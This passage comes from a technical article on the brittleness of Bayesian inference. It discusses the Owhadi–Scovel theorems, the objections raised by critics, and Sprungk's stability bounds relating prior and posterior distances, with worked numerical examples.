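These values of θ have a prior probability of 0.001, and the measurement is very improbable under them. With the notch, it is more than a thousand times less probable under all the other values combined, so these values get most of the posterior probability. A mirror-image notch that spares only values of θ below 0.001 would give a posterior mean of about 0.002. Mixtures of the two altered models can produce any posterior mean in between.

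Before the measurement arrives, the two models are almost impossible to tell apart. For a given θ, the probability of any event in a thousand fresh measurements differs between them by at most about 0.001. Owhadi and Scovel defend total variation as a measure of closeness on this basis, since no realistic amount of data would let an analyst rule out models that differ by, say, 10⁻⁹. Once a measurement has fallen inside the notch, the models are easy to distinguish, because the evidence for the second is about 800,000 times smaller than for the first.

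More data doesn't necessarily help. With a hundred measurements, someone could put a notch around each one, which would multiply the likelihood by 10⁻⁹⁰⁰ while removing at most a hundred times as much probability as a single notch. Owhadi and colleagues argue that when the data are nearly impossible under the altered distributions, extra measurements make brittleness worse, because each one multiplies the likelihood by another tiny factor.

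### When the analyst specifies only some features

The perturbation theorem assumes that the analyst starts with a complete model. But the expert in the first section could offer only three statements about a response rate, and many priors are consistent with them. The finite-information theorem applies to cases like this, where the prior is only partly specified.

The theorem depends on a distinction between two ways of describing a class of priors. An analyst might allow any normal prior, whatever its centre and width. This class has *finite dimension* (here, two) because only two numbers can vary. Alternatively, the analyst might fix a few features and allow every prior that has them. That class has *finite codimension* because finitely many features are fixed and infinitely many can vary.

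Statisticians already knew that small changes within a class of finite dimension have small effects on the posterior. Owhadi and colleagues argue that using such a class assumes too much, because reducing the open questions to a finite number requires settling infinitely many others. A class of finite codimension more accurately describes what an analyst knows, but Bayesian inference over such a class is brittle.

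A small example shows why. Measurements lie between 0 and 1, the quantity of interest is their mean m, and the analyst has settled on a uniform prior for m but nothing else. One measurement comes in at 0.5. An unhelpful colleague completes the prior as follows:

- For every m below 0.99, the data distribution puts probability m on exactly 1 and the rest on exactly 0.
- For every m of 0.99 or more, it puts probability 2(1 − m) on exactly 0.5 and the rest on exactly 1.

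In both cases the mean of the distribution is m, so the prior for m is still uniform. But the measurement at 0.5 rules out every m below 0.99, and the posterior mean is about 0.993. Reversing the construction gives a posterior mean of about 0.007. The analyst specified the entire prior distribution of m, the quantity she wanted to estimate, but this did not constrain the posterior.

The theorem generalises this construction. Write q for the list of features that the analyst has settled, and suppose two conditions hold for the recorded data:

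- For almost every q, some data distribution with those features gives at least one recorded interval as little probability as we like.
- For every γ > 0, there is a positive prior probability of a q for which some data distribution gives every recorded interval positive probability and has Φ within γ of its maximum.

Then U(Π | B) equals the maximum of Φ over all data distributions under consideration. A matching result shows that the lower bound equals the minimum. In the example, the distributions on 0 and 1 satisfy the first condition, and the distributions that include 0.5 satisfy the second.

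The analyst could try to prevent this by specifying more features. The natural candidates are *moments*, the average values of X, X², X³ and so on. For distributions between 0 and 1, the infinite list of moments determines the distribution. Suppose she specifies the joint prior distribution of the first k moments, which is far more than any expert could supply.

Owhadi and colleagues show that this does not help. For any possible values of the first k moments, there is a distribution with exactly those moments that puts all its probability on at most k + 1 points. If the data include at least k + 2 distinct values whose recorded intervals do not overlap, at least one interval contains none of those points, so the distribution gives the data probability zero.

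The colleague uses distributions like this except when the mean is close to 1, where he chooses distributions that also put a little probability on the observed values. The prior for the first k moments is exactly what the analyst asked for, but the posterior mean is close to 1. As δ shrinks to zero, the lower and upper bounds on the posterior mean approach 0 and 1, no matter how many moments she specifies or how many measurements she takes.

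### How fine the measurements have to be

If there is only one measurement, k + 2 distinct values are not available, and the result depends more heavily on the resolution. In *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), Owhadi and Scovel calculate a guarantee for this case. Their prior is uniform over all possible values of the first k moments, so the expected mean is 1/2. Wherever the measurement falls,

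U(Π | B) ≥ 1 − 4e × (2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1))

where e is about 2.718. With k = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the quantity in brackets is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ and its cube root is about 0.0090. Multiplying by 4e, which is about 10.9, gives 0.098. Some prior in the class therefore has a posterior mean of at least about 0.90, and by symmetry another has one of at most about 0.10.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the analyst specifies more moments:

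| Moments specified (k) | Guarantee rises above 0 when δ is below | Guarantee reaches 0.9 when δ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 5 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻²³ |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The upper bound can never be below zero, so with five moments the formula gives no information until δ is near 10⁻¹², a precision few instruments reach.

Part of the reason is that specifying moments limits the prior probability available for an extreme answer. With one moment, a tenth of the prior has a mean above 0.9. With five moments, the calculation can rely on only 0.1⁵ of the prior, or one part in 100,000. The colleague must then make the data almost impossible under nearly all of the remaining prior, which some combinations of moments allow only if the recorded interval is extremely narrow.

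But the formula guarantees only a minimum for the upper bound, and the true upper bound can be much higher. In the example with one moment and a measurement at 0.5, the upper bound is 1 at any resolution fine enough to distinguish the measurement from 0 and 1.

Additional measurements also make inference much more brittle. Suppose the analyst specifies five moments and then records seven values, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7, each to within 0.04. The seven intervals do not overlap, so the argument about k + 1 points applies and the posterior mean can be anywhere from 0 to 1, even though a resolution of 0.04 is coarse. Owhadi and Scovel remark that brittleness is, counterintuitively, harder to obtain with one measurement than with several.

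This argument can fail at a fixed resolution δ if the analyst specifies enough moments. If δ is 0.05, only about ten non-overlapping intervals fit between 0 and 1, so the argument fails with more than eight or nine moments. Owhadi and colleagues acknowledge that, for a fixed δ, brittleness may disappear when k is large enough.

### Bounds that widen as the data improve

Before any measurement, every prior in the moment example gives an expected mean of 1/2. Afterwards, the posterior means range from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this widening after observing data *dilation*, and this is an extreme case.

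The same thing happens if the analyst knows even less. Suppose she wants the probability that a measurement is at least 3/4, and assumes only that the expected mean is 3/8. Before she sees the data, this probability can be at most 1/2. Putting half the probability at 3/4 and half at 0 gives a mean of 3/8, and putting more than half at or above 3/4 would make the mean too high. After she sees any finely recorded data, the upper bound is 1.

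More precise measurements make this worse. According to Owhadi and colleagues, adding random noise to the measurements narrows the bounds, and as the noise grows, they return to their values before the data. Taken at face value, this means that an analyst becomes less uncertain by measuring less precisely.

Noise reduces the range because it makes the data less informative, so the data cannot rule out much under any completion of the prior. A precise measurement has a very small probability under every continuous distribution. Owhadi and Scovel explain that conditioning on such an event assumes that the prior is accurate about very small probabilities. An analyst who has specified a few moments, or a model accurate to within 0.001, has no information about probabilities that small.

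Related results exist outside Bayesian statistics. In 1956, Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage showed that some standard statistical tasks, including estimating a mean with a guaranteed limit on the error, are impossible without restricting the possible distributions. For example, if measurements can be any real number, there could be a one-in-a-million chance of the value one billion. That chance would raise the mean by about 1,000, but a sample of a thousand measurements would almost certainly not include the value.

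This cannot happen when every measurement lies between 0 and 1, because an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance then moves the mean by at most a millionth. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, implies that for any such distribution, the average of 1,000 measurements has at least a 98.6% chance of being within 0.05 of the true mean. Yet the posterior means in the moment example range from 0 to 1 after those same measurements. The data contain plenty of information about the mean, but conditioning every prior in the class on the particular data observed does not give a reliable answer.

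### Where the theorems do not apply

The theorems do not show that all Bayesian inference is brittle, and Owhadi and colleagues state two main exemptions.

One is for problems with finitely many possible outcomes. A coin toss has two, and a fair coin lands heads half the time, so reducing the probability of heads to zero would require a change of 0.5. If the change can be at most 0.001, the probability can fall only to 0.499. In the bag of 102 coins, making this change to all the fair coins raises the posterior probability of the odd coin from 0.910 to 0.912.

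Rounding does not automatically put a continuous problem into this category. A measurement between 0 and 1 recorded to six decimals has about a million possible outcomes, and most of them have a tiny probability in any smooth model, so changing the model by 0.001 is more than enough to reduce the probability of one of them to zero. The perturbation theorem fixes the size of the change first, then requires a resolution fine enough for that change to have this effect. If the resolution is fixed first, sufficiently small changes cannot have it.

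The other exemption is for problems where only finitely many features of the data distribution are unknown and the analyst is right about the rest. For example, slightly moving the centre of the normal prior barely changed the posterior mean. Large changes to the prior can still have large effects in these problems, as when a tenfold wider prior reversed the result of the point-null test.

An analyst can also make a continuous problem more robust by recording the data coarsely. Owhadi and colleagues confirm that this works if the categories are wide enough, but it gives up some consistency. Someone who sorts measurements into ten bins can eventually learn the probability of each bin, but not how the measurements are distributed within it.

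Both theorems also depend on their measures of closeness. Total variation and Prokhorov distance allow a density to fall by a factor of a billion over a short enough interval, while a measure that limits proportional changes would forbid such a drop. The forum post *comments on when bayesian inference shatters* objects to this permissiveness and to choosing the worst model only after the data are known.

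## Should a worst case built around the observed data count?

Timothy Wallstrom and David Higdon of Los Alamos National Laboratory set out the main objection to the brittleness theorems in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?* (2013), soon after the first theorem appeared. They accept that the proofs are correct but argue that no analyst would ever hold one of the extreme models, because these are tuned to measurements that nobody had seen when the analyst chose the model.

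### A model with notches at the data

Their main example uses beta distributions, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The density of a measurement at x is proportional to

x^(20θ − 1) × (1 − x)^(20(1 − θ) − 1)

This curve has mean θ and, when θ is 0.30, a standard deviation of 0.1. The prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. Wallstrom and Higdon drew four measurements with θ = 0.30 and got 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40. The posterior mean is 0.26, close to the true value.

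Now someone cuts a narrow notch out of the curve at each of the four measurements, for every θ below 0.99. If each notch is 0.00001 wide, the probability of any event changes by at most 0.0002 under any θ. But the data are now impossible for every θ below 0.99, so the posterior mean is above 0.99. If θ were 0.99, a single measurement of 0.40 or less would have a probability of about 4 in 10 billion, and four of them about 10⁻³⁸. With θ = 0.30, four measurements that low happen about half the time.

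The evidence for the notched model is roughly 10⁵¹ times smaller than for the original. Even an analyst who initially considered the notched model a billion times more probable than the original would abandon it after four measurements.

Analysts who doubt their model usually suspect that the curve has roughly the right shape but not exactly the right formula. Wallstrom and Higdon point out that this is different from worrying about notches at the exact positions of future measurements. Nobody would know where to put the notches before the data arrive. If someone had to place the four notches in advance, the chance that any of four measurements would land in one would be below 0.001. If none did, the notched model would give practically the same answer as the original.

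### Does every sensitivity analysis do the same?

*Brittleness and Bayesian Inference*, a longer report Wallstrom wrote a month earlier, makes the stronger claim that the extreme priors "are not valid priors" because they depend on the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that this argument would rule out all sensitivity analysis, since the worst prior in any such analysis depends on the data.

They are right about the method. In Berger's example, the Cauchy prior gives a higher estimate than the normal prior when the measurement is 4.5, and a lower one when it is −4.5. Which prior is extreme depends on the measurement, and that is no reason to reject either. Each notched model is also legitimate, and someone could have written it down before seeing the data. Wallstrom and Higdon accept this in their shorter paper, where they say that the set of nearby models does not refer to the data but is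 so large that it contains models "pre-adapted" to every possible dataset.

The reply is less convincing against that version of the objection. The normal and Cauchy priors were both candidates before the measurement, because both fitted what the expert had said. No one proposed the notched model, which is in the set only because its total variation distance is small enough.

One could object that notched models depend too much on the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that this objection is circular, because more tuning to the data produces more brittleness, so a rule against too much tuning would guarantee in advance that no analysis is ever brittle. But one can limit tuning without looking at how brittle the result is, by fixing both priors first and then asking how often random data would give them widely different posteriors. Owhadi and colleagues propose a measure of this kind, by which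 the notched beta model is harmless, and they concede that bounds calculated for fixed data "are not the sole measure of robustness".

However, the same measure does not clear every extreme prior. Wallstrom and Higdon return to the analyst who has specified only a uniform prior for the mean. In their version, if the mean is 0.99 or less, all measurements equal it. If the mean is higher, there is also a small probability of getting the values actually observed. Even a million different measurements, all below 0.1, then give a posterior mean above 0.99.

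Wallstrom and Higdon say the biggest problem with this model is that it refers to the data, but that reference can be removed. If a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 replaced the observed values, anyone could write the prior down before taking a measurement, and any two distinct measurements would still rule out every mean up to 0.99. Their better objection is that identical measurements are implausible in most continuous problems. An analyst who rejects the prior for that reason is using knowledge about the spread of the data that she had left out of her specification.

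Wasserman (2013) did not think the objection settled the matter. Four months after Wallstrom and Higdon's paper, he wrote in *Wasserman on Wasserman* that the brittleness results "remain unanswered in my opinion".

### Evans's review

In his review for *Mathematical Reviews*, Michael Evans also argues that the set of priors may be too large. If it includes a prior that puts all its probability on the data distributions with the highest mean, the upper bound is as high as possible regardless of the data, and we learn nothing about Bayesian inference from that. Evans sees no clear reason to accept every prior that has a given distribution of moments, and he thinks the result has little impact without such a reason.

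He also argues that every real statistical problem is finite, because instruments have limited range and accuracy. Continuous distributions only approximate this, so he blames the mathematics for any paradox that disappears when everything is finite. This argument is weaker, because measurements rounded to six decimals still leave room for a notch.

Evans advises checking the model first and then the prior. A model is suspect if the data would be surprising under every distribution in it. The notched beta model fails this check because the data have probability zero for θ below 0.99 and are extremely improbable for all other values. A prior is suspect if the true parameter value appears to lie in its tails.

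He also objects that the paper judges robustness by the posterior mean alone. He prefers an estimate that does not depend on the prior for the quantity of interest, though it still depends on the prior for everything else about the data distribution, given that quantity. In the example with a million measurements, the prior for the mean never changes and that second prior causes the whole problem, so Evans's estimate would also be above 0.99.

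### What if no model may make the data improbable?

Many of the extreme models make the observed data almost impossible under most of the prior. Owhadi and colleagues tested whether forbidding this would restore robustness. They returned to the example of an analyst who wants the probability that a measurement between 0 and 1 is at least *a*, and who assumes only that the expected mean is *m*. This time they allowed only data distributions that give the recorded data between 1/α and α times the probability given by some reference distribution, such as the uniform distribution.

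The prior with the highest posterior value needs only two data distributions. The first has nearly all its probability at *a*, and the second has nearly all of it at 0. The first must have a prior probability of m/a for the expected mean to be *m*. Each distribution also has a tiny probability at every recorded value. These tiny probabilities make the data α times as probable under the first distribution as under the reference, and 1/α times as probable under the second. When the measurements are very precise, they are too small to affect either distribution's mean.

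The prior odds of the first distribution are m/(a − m), and the data multiply these odds by α². The upper bound on the posterior value is therefore

U = 1 / (1 + (a − m)/(m × α²))

With a = 3/4 and m = 3/8, as before, the prior odds are even and the bound is 1/(1 + 1/α²). If α is 1, the analyst learns nothing from the data and the bound stays at 0.5. It is 0.8 if α is 2 and 0.99 if α is 10, however many measurements there are.

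An analyst might instead know the probability of each measurement to within a factor γ. With n measurements these factors multiply, so α becomes γⁿ and the bound becomes 1/(1 + γ^(−2n)).

| Measurements | Bound if each probability is within 1% (γ = 1.01) | Bound if each is within 10% (γ = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.548 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.9999 |
| 200 | 0.98 | above 0.9999 |

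More data make the bound worse, even when the analyst knows every probability to within 1%.

These figures still come from models built around the data. The limits apply only at the recorded values, so nobody could write down the set of allowed distributions before taking the measurements, and both distributions in the worst prior have their slivers where the measurements fell. To reach 0.9999 with 50 measurements, every error must also favor the first distribution, which must overstate all 50 probabilities by 10% while the second understates all 50 by the same factor. If those hundred errors went up or down at random, they would typically change the odds by a factor of about 2.6, moving the probability from 0.5 to about 0.72 or 0.28.

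### Do learning and robustness conflict?

Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness are "antagonistic properties". In this example, the same differences in probability that let the analyst learn from the data also let the choice of prior change the answer.

Applying the limit everywhere makes the answer very stable, but only because the limit nearly determines it before any data arrive. If we drop the assumption about the mean and require every density to stay within a factor of 1.1 of the uniform one at every possible measurement, the probability of a measurement of at least 3/4 lies between 0.227 and 0.275, whatever the prior and the data.

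Still, large differences in the probability of the data do not cause brittleness on their own. In the bag of 102 coins, ten heads are 1,024 times as probable under the odd coin as under a fair one, while α = 10 allows a factor of only 100 between the two extreme distributions. Yet miscounting the coins hardly changed the answer, because the analyst knew what kinds of coin were in the bag. The conflict is severe when the analyst has fixed a few features of the prior and left infinitely many open, and Owhadi and colleagues limit their conclusion to that situation.

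### A missing stability condition

Owhadi and colleagues compare the problem to one in numerical simulation. A program that simulates a moving wave divides space into cells and time into steps. For many simple methods, the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy (CFL) condition requires that the wave cross no more than one cell per step. If the wave moves at 10 metres per second through one-metre cells, each step can last at most a tenth of a second. With longer steps, rounding errors grow until they dominate the solution.

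Simulations still need this rule even though breaking it can produce results that look absurd. They argue that absurd worst priors are likewise a reason to look for a condition that would keep Bayesian inference stable. They expect the condition to depend on how tightly the model class limits the probability of the data, on the set of priors, and on the resolution of the measurements. In 2015 they had not found one, and suggested that in the meantime coarse models may be safer than very detailed ones.

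The comparison is imperfect because ordinary rounding errors are enough to ruin an unstable simulation, whereas an ordinary error in a statistical model will rarely put a notch at a measurement. There is also little evidence from practice. In a discussion of the results, Owhadi and Scovel mentioned five or six analyses of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill whose intervals for the total leak had no value in common, but they said their sources were anecdotal. Analyses can also disagree that much simply because they start from different assumptions.

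Some ordinary numerical errors can do real damage, though, even when nobody has tuned them to the data. Suppose a program represents the prior for the bag of a million coins by 10,000 random draws from that prior. There is a 99% chance that none of the draws is the odd coin, in which case the program's prior is the same as that of the colleague who was certain that all the coins are fair.

Owhadi and Scovel proved a general result of this kind for random rather than fixed data. They worry most about calculations that repeatedly use an approximate posterior as the next prior, as a climate model might.

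In comments on a 2015 post by Owhadi and colleagues, the statistician Christian Hennig answered that a Bayesian can refuse any prior with a gap where the truth might be. That is good advice for someone who writes a prior by hand, but it is harder to follow when a computer approximates the prior.

### Would smoothness help?

Hennig also asked whether requiring densities to be smooth, or to have a single peak, would help by ruling out sudden drops at the data. Owhadi and Scovel replied that their newer results do not rely on sudden drops. Their reply did not settle whether smoothness would protect against notches.

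For a completely specified model, limiting how sharply a rival density can depart from the original can protect against such a worst case. Suppose the difference between the two densities has a slope of at most 10 and the total change is at most 0.001. Lowering the density by d at one measurement then requires a V-shaped notch that removes a probability of d²/10, so d can be at most 0.1. In the beta example with θ = 0.30, the densities at the four measurements are between 1.5 and 3.9. Shallow notches at all four would reduce the likelihood of that θ by less than 10%, and the posterior mean would stay within about 0.01 of 0.26. The protection is weaker for outliers, because a density below 0.1 at a measurement can still be lowered to zero there.

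Smoothness helps an analyst much less if she has specified only a prior for the mean. Suppose her prior is uniform between 0.2 and 0.8, and she allows only densities with a single peak and slopes of at most 100. A colleague could give each mean below 0.79 a triangular density 0.2 wide, centred on that mean. For higher means, he could mix a similar triangle with a uniform distribution, giving the uniform part 1% of the weight.

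Any two measurements clearly more than 0.2 apart then rule out every mean below 0.79, whatever their values. The colleague's prior needs no notches, and he can choose it without knowing the data in advance. The analyst would have to specify how the spread of the measurements can depend on their mean to exclude this prior.

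## Which small changes leave the posterior nearly the same?

Restricting the models is one way to exclude notches. Another is to choose a measure of distance under which a notched model no longer counts as close to the original.

In the forum thread *comments on when bayesian inference shatters*, one participant argued that the choice of distance was the whole problem. Wrongly setting a small prior probability to zero barely changes the prior in total variation distance, but Bayes' rule can never undo that mistake. The participant wanted to see a useful distance under which Bayesian inference is stable before calling this a complete rebuttal.

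Another participant proposed measuring the distance between two priors by the largest absolute logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they give to any hypothesis. Inference is stable under this distance. If no probability differs by more than 1%, the evidence also differs by at most 1%, so the posterior probabilities differ by at most about 2%, whatever the data. But the distance is so strict that normal priors centred on 0 and 0.1 are infinitely far apart, because the ratio of their densities at θ, e^(0.1θ − 0.005), has no upper limit. Yet moving the centre by 0.1 in the first section changed the posterior mean only from 1.6 to 1.62.

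According to a guess in one reply, KL divergence would not exclude notches that stop short of zero. The two models of a measurement between 0 and 1 support this. The notch divides the density by a billion, whose natural logarithm is 20.7, but a measurement has less than a one-in-a-million chance of landing in the notch. The KL divergence from the original data distribution to the notched one is therefore below 0.00003 for every θ.

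### Comparing likelihoods at the observed data

*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2020) traces brittleness to how the brittleness theorems measure the distance between two models. They fix θ and add up the models' differences over all the data that could have occurred, so a narrow notch contributes almost nothing to the sum. But Bayes' rule uses only the likelihood of the data that did occur, and the two models can disagree completely there even when the sum is small.

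Sprungk instead fixes the data and averages the absolute difference between the two likelihoods over θ, weighted by the prior. If this average is D, the total variation distance between the posteriors is at most D/Z, where Z is the evidence under the original model. In the notch example, the likelihood of the observed measurement falls to almost zero over 99.9% of the prior mass. D is therefore about 0.42, the same as Z, so D/Z is about 1 and the two models are far apart by this measure.

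Owhadi and colleagues expected a stability condition to depend on how well the analyst knows the probability of the data, and Sprungk's does. His condition is demanding because the analyst must know the likelihood of the recorded data with an average error well below Z. No realistic sample could confirm that accuracy, because it would not reveal a narrow notch.

In many scientific problems, the analyst assumes that a measurement is the output of a physical model plus normally distributed noise, so every data distribution is a normal curve and none has a notch. Latz (2019), in *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems*, proves that under this assumption, with finitely many measurements, the posterior varies continuously with the data for any physical model, even a black box. In the notched model, by contrast, moving the measurement by a millionth, just out of the notch, changes the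 posterior mean from 0.998 to 0.5.

### Changing the prior but not the likelihood

Sprungk's other theorems keep the data and the likelihood fixed and change only the prior. Multiply the likelihood by a constant so that its largest value is 1. This does not affect the posterior, and it makes Z a number between 0 and 1, which is small when most of the prior sits on values that fit the data badly. Then

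distance between posteriors ≤ (2/Z) × distance between priors

where both distances are total variation. Mathematicians call a relationship like this *Lipschitz*, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

To prove the bound, suppose the two priors are t apart. The posterior probability of an event is the event's contribution to the evidence divided by the total evidence, Z. Because the likelihood never exceeds 1, switching priors changes the numerator and the denominator by at most t each. Each change moves the posterior probability by at most t/Z, so the total change is at most 2t/Z. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) halves this bound to t/Z.

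The two analysts with the million coins show that no smaller constant would work. Their priors are a millionth apart. After ten heads, Z is about 0.00098 under her prior, so their posteriors can be at most 0.001 apart. The limit rises to 0.51 after twenty heads and 0.999 after thirty. Their posteriors differ by exactly these limits because his probability for the odd coin stays at zero.

Sprungk's theorem is compatible with both brittleness theorems. The perturbation theorem involves a change to the likelihood, which Sprungk holds fixed here. Even if we combine prior and likelihood into one distribution over data distributions, as Owhadi and colleagues do, the notched model is 0.999 away from the original in total variation, because the two share only the curves with θ of 0.999 or more. The finite-information theorem allows every prior with certain features, and Sprungk points out that this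 set is very different from a small neighbourhood of one prior.

A small Z can still make an ordinary-looking change important. Suppose Z is 0.01, and someone moves a fraction ε of the prior, taken evenly from everywhere, to the single value that fits the data best. The likelihood there is 1, so the moved fraction adds ε to the new evidence and the rest of the prior adds (1 − ε) × 0.01. A formula that Peter Huber published in 1973, which Sprungk quotes, shows that no other use of the same fraction could give any value more posterior probability.

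| Share of prior moved (ε) | Posterior probability of the best-fitting value | Limit from 1/Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 100% |
| 10% | 91.7% | none |

Moving 1% of the prior onto the best-fitting value of θ gives that value half the posterior. An estimate of θ may still barely move, because the best-fitting value is usually close to where the posterior already was. In the earlier example, replacing a thousandth of the prior could affect 68% of the posterior but shifted its mean by only 0.22. But someone testing whether θ exactly equals the best-fitting value would get a very different answer.

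Statisticians call this kind of change *contamination*. It is also milder than some other changes of the same size in total variation distance, because it leaves every possibility with at least 99% of its original prior probability and so cannot rule any out. Another change of that size could remove all the probability from a region that initially had 1%, and the region's posterior probability would then be zero whatever the data.

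Sprungk proves similar limits for three other distances. *Hellinger distance* compares the square roots of two densities, and distributions that are close in it are generally also close in total variation, and vice versa. *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the table, Z is now the smaller of the evidences under the two priors.

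| Distance | Limit on the distance between posteriors | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hellinger | (2/Z) × distance between priors | none |
| KL divergence | (1/Z) × sum of the divergences in both directions | both priors rule out the same events |
| Wasserstein | ((1 + RS)²/Z²) × distance between priors | possible values of θ at most R apart; likelihood has slope at most S |

### Why sensitivity grows with the data

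The evidence Z usually shrinks as data accumulate, because the likelihood becomes negligible over more of the prior. In the example with a standard normal prior and measurements averaging 0.25, 1/Z is about 10 after 100 measurements, 103 after 10,000 and 1,032 after a million. 1/Z grows roughly as √n for one parameter and much faster for several. For ten unknown means, each with 100 measurements averaging close to zero, 1/Z is about 10 billion.

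Paul Gustafson and Larry Wasserman had found the same pattern in 1995. To measure local sensitivity, they divided the change in the posterior by the change in the prior, let the change in the prior shrink to zero, and looked for the direction that made the ratio largest. Sprungk reports that, for several classes of changes, they showed this sensitivity grows without limit as observations accumulate and calculated how fast.

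This is compatible with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which implies that the prior stops mattering as data accumulate. The theorem applies to two fixed priors that both have positive density at the truth, and their posteriors come to agree as data are added. Gustafson and Wasserman instead fix the data and look for the change to the prior that alters the posterior most. With more data, changing the prior on a smaller region can have that effect. Sprungk notes that for any continuous prior and any ε, one can remove a small enough region around the truth while changing the prior by less than ε. As data accumulate, the total variation distance between the two posteriors approaches 1.

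A distance of 1 can correspond to a small error. Suppose the prior is standard normal, the best-fitting value is 0, and a second analyst moves all the prior probability within 0.001 of zero onto the point 0.001. That region holds about 0.08% of the prior, so the Wasserstein distance between the two priors is at most 0.0000016. With unlimited data, the original posterior settles at 0 and the second analyst's at 0.001. The Wasserstein distance between the posteriors is more than 600 times the distance between the priors, but the second analyst's error is only 0.001.

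Sprungk's upper bounds don't prove that sensitivity must grow as the posterior concentrates, because the actual change may be far smaller than the bound. His constructions show that it does grow, and *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) adds lower bounds for Wasserstein distance. These lower bounds confirm that more concentrated posteriors are more sensitive to the prior, at least when the data have the same marginal likelihood under both priors.

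### What if the data are random?

All these results take the data as given. Owhadi and Scovel also asked whether robustness would return if the data were random, so that nobody could choose the worst prior for one particular dataset. They adapted a definition that Frank Hampel introduced for ordinary estimators. An analysis is *qualitatively robust* if, for any tolerance ε, there is some δ such that every prior within δ of the original gives a posterior within ε of the original posterior, with probability at least 1 − ε, once there are enough data.

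Their counterexamples use a mixture. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. One analyst's prior for the chance of heads is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A second analyst starts with the same prior but moves a millionth of its probability to the range between 0.5 and 1, also spread evenly. After 100 flips with 70 heads, the second analyst gives the upper range a probability of only about 3%. After 200 flips with 140 heads, she gives it more than 99%. With more flips, her posterior settles at 0.7, while the first analyst's settles at 0.5.

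The standard theorem on consistency, which Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965, requires the prior to give some probability, however small, to every neighbourhood of the truth, as measured by KL divergence. Consistency can therefore depend on so little probability that removing it would barely change the prior. Owhadi and Scovel proved that inference is not qualitatively robust, in total variation, over the class of priors that satisfy Schwartz's condition. Their proof does not require a wrong model or measurements of any particular precision, and the priors involved have no notches at the data. It does not show that every prior in the class is fragile.

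No prior is robust if the range of the parameters is unbounded, for the reason given in the first section. If the range is bounded (compact) and the model is correct, a prior that follows Cromwell's rule is robust, but perhaps only to extremely small changes. If we divide the range into N separate regions, at least one has a prior probability of 1/N or less, so a change of that size can remove all the prior probability from it. A single parameter between 0 and 1 has 50 regions of width 0.02, so a change of 2% can empty one. Ten such parameters have about 10^17 regions, so a change of about 10^-17 is enough. Owhadi and Scovel infer that the most robust prior spreads its probability as evenly as possible.

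The third case is a wrong model, where they argue that even a smooth prior over a bounded range is fragile, though they give a mechanism and not a general theorem. Take the coin from the first section that lands heads 90% of the time, although the analyst believes it came from the bag of 102. If she gives a millionth of her prior to a coin with exactly that bias, then after 60 flips with 54 heads she is more than 99.9% sure of it. Without that millionth, she goes on believing the coin is fair, however many times she flips it. The two posteriors differ this much because the model was so wrong. The posterior is unstable here, but the small change improves the analysis, so the example is a better argument for leaving room for unlisted possibilities than for distrusting Bayes' rule.

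In the comments on the 2015 post by Owhadi and colleagues, Hennig advised refusing priors with gaps, because the analyst chooses her own prior. He contrasted this with the data distribution, where robustness to small changes matters because the data might really come from the changed distribution and nobody could tell.

Owhadi and Scovel agreed about bounded ranges with correct models, and conceded that their simplest example might not seem "very remarkable", but maintained that the other two cases remain a problem. For unbounded ranges, however, the damage is also limited. Keeping the posterior at least 0.1 away from the truth requires removing from the prior an interval 0.2 wide, centred on the truth. Under a standard normal prior, that interval has a probability below a millionth only if the truth is more than about 4.8 from zero. So a change of a millionth does this much harm only if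 the prior had already almost excluded the truth.

A change to the prior that is small in KL divergence cannot remove the small part of it on which consistency depends, because the divergence is infinite when the new prior rules out something the original allowed. Owhadi and Scovel conclude that such changes leave the posteriors close in the limit of infinite data, even though the sensitivity for a fixed dataset may grow without limit.

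### Approximate posteriors that become priors

A bad prior is harder to reject when a computer approximates a posterior and then uses that approximation as the prior for the next batch of data.

The standard tool for such approximations is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws random samples from a posterior by a long sequence of small steps. Theorists usually analyse its accuracy in total variation distance. Owhadi and Scovel argue that accuracy in this sense does not guarantee that repeated updating is stable. Using KL divergence would be safer, but it would require tracking whole densities, which becomes impractical with many parameters. They warn that the final predictions would be very unstable without very tight control of numerical errors at each step.

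When the likelihood is exact, Sprungk's theorem with the improved constant implies that a total variation error in the prior grows by a factor of at most 1/Z in each update. If Z is 0.5 in each of ten updates, an initial error of a millionth can grow to at most about 0.001. If Z is 0.1 each time, the bound grows by a factor of 10 billion and is too large to be informative.

Applying the limit again at every step can be far too pessimistic, though, because the same error is unlikely to fall on the best-fitting values every time. Instead, we can apply the limit once to all the remaining data. In the normal example, an error in the original prior grows at most about tenfold over 100 measurements, even if the analyst processes them one at a time. An error introduced at a later step has fewer measurements left to magnify it. Errors are dangerous when new data fall in a region to which the current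 approximation gives almost no probability. This happened to the program that represented a million coins by 10,000 random draws and missed the one unusual coin.

Repeated updating is easier to analyse if the same distance measures the error before and after each step. *Operator learning meets inverse problems* (2025) proves such a bound, under minimal assumptions, for the *Dudley metric*, a relative of Wasserstein distance. A similar bound for a stricter version of Wasserstein distance is still an open problem, and would also control errors in the posterior's variances and correlations.

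### Distances adapted to the problem

Several of these distances are *integral probability metrics*. Each is the largest difference between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, over a chosen set of test functions. The set of all functions with values between 0 and 1 gives total variation distance, and the set of all functions with a slope of at most 1 gives Wasserstein distance.

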